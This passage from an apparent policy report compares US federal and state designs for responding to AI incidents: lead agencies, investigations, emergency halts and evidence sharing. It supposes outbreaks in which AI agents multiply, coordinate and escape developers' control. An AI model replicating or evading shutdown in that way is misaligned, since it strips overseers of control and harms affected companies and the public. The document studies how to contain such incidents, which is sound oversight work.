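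Whether states can expand their role depends partly on Congress. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards that states could add to. The three Commerce bills have since moved in that direction.

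The July version of the FRONTIER Act also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports and referrals from the federal regulator. A state prosecutor who receives a complaint from a hacked company could then find out whether a developer had reported losing control of its agents the same week.

### One lead agency or several

The best argument for a single lead agency is that it could respond faster. When agents are multiplying, a two-day disagreement over who should call the cloud companies could leave four times as many copies to remove. Victims and companies would also know whom to contact, and Congress could hold the agency accountable if it failed to act.

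A single lead would also prevent conflicting orders. If Congress passed both the Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act as they stand, the homeland security secretary and the commerce secretary could each order a company to halt the same model. One might want it shut down immediately, while the other wanted to keep an isolated copy running to study how it coordinated with other agents. Lieu's bill requires the two secretaries to consult but has no process for resolving a disagreement.

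Investigations are different because two agencies can usually study the same server image without interfering with each other. A single investigator that started with the wrong theory might collect the wrong evidence, and logs that nobody saved in the first week may be gone by the time it reconsiders. A sole lead is also a single point of failure. CISA and CAISI have both lost staff, and the White House can redirect either agency.

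The table compares the designs by the four jobs described at the start. The last row shows how several agencies could share them.

| Design | Receiving the first report | Investigating | Ordering emergency measures | Lasting remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security lead | CISA, within 15 days | CISA, with subpoenas | Homeland security secretary | Fines and civil suits |
| Commerce regulator | The new regulator | The regulator, with help from evaluators or verification organisations | The government, through power to block or halt models | Standards, penalties and, under the SAFE AI Act, liability |
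| Independent investigator | The board, directly or through other agencies | The board, with subpoenas | Nobody on the board | Public recommendations |
| Stronger state role | A state office | State attorneys general, and the office if lawmakers empower it | State courts | Penalties, court orders and state rules |
| Shared leadership | Any agency, which must alert the rest | FBI and safety investigators in parallel | One official named in advance | Each body under its own law |

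Shared leadership would need firmer rules than PPD-41 provides, because the directive assigns no one to find out why an AI system failed. Congress could give that job to an independent board, or to CAISI, along with subpoena power, until a board exists. CAISI could start sooner, but it would be a poor choice for investigating models it had tested itself.

The agencies would also have to settle who has priority. The FBI could reasonably go first while it had evidence that a person had sent the agents, since a suspect might flee or destroy records. But it should have to justify that priority again every few days, which aviation law does not require. In a fast outbreak, investigators could lose the evidence they needed if a mistaken handover lasted even two weeks.

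Arranging to share evidence is harder than drawing up a list of leaders. Whoever seized a server could copy it for the other investigators within a day, unless a judge or a senior intelligence official gave a written reason to withhold it. More people would then handle sensitive material, increasing the risk of leaks. Companies might also say less if they knew that every answer would reach a prosecutor. One compromise is to share logs, weights and internal documents with all the investigators but withhold voluntary safety interviews from prosecutors.

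One official could order containment while the FBI looked for a person behind the outbreak and safety investigators examined the model, even if the agencies disagreed on whether they were dealing with a botnet, a cyberattack or an AI failure. The official would need legal authority over both cloud companies and AI developers, which Lieu's bill probably would not provide.
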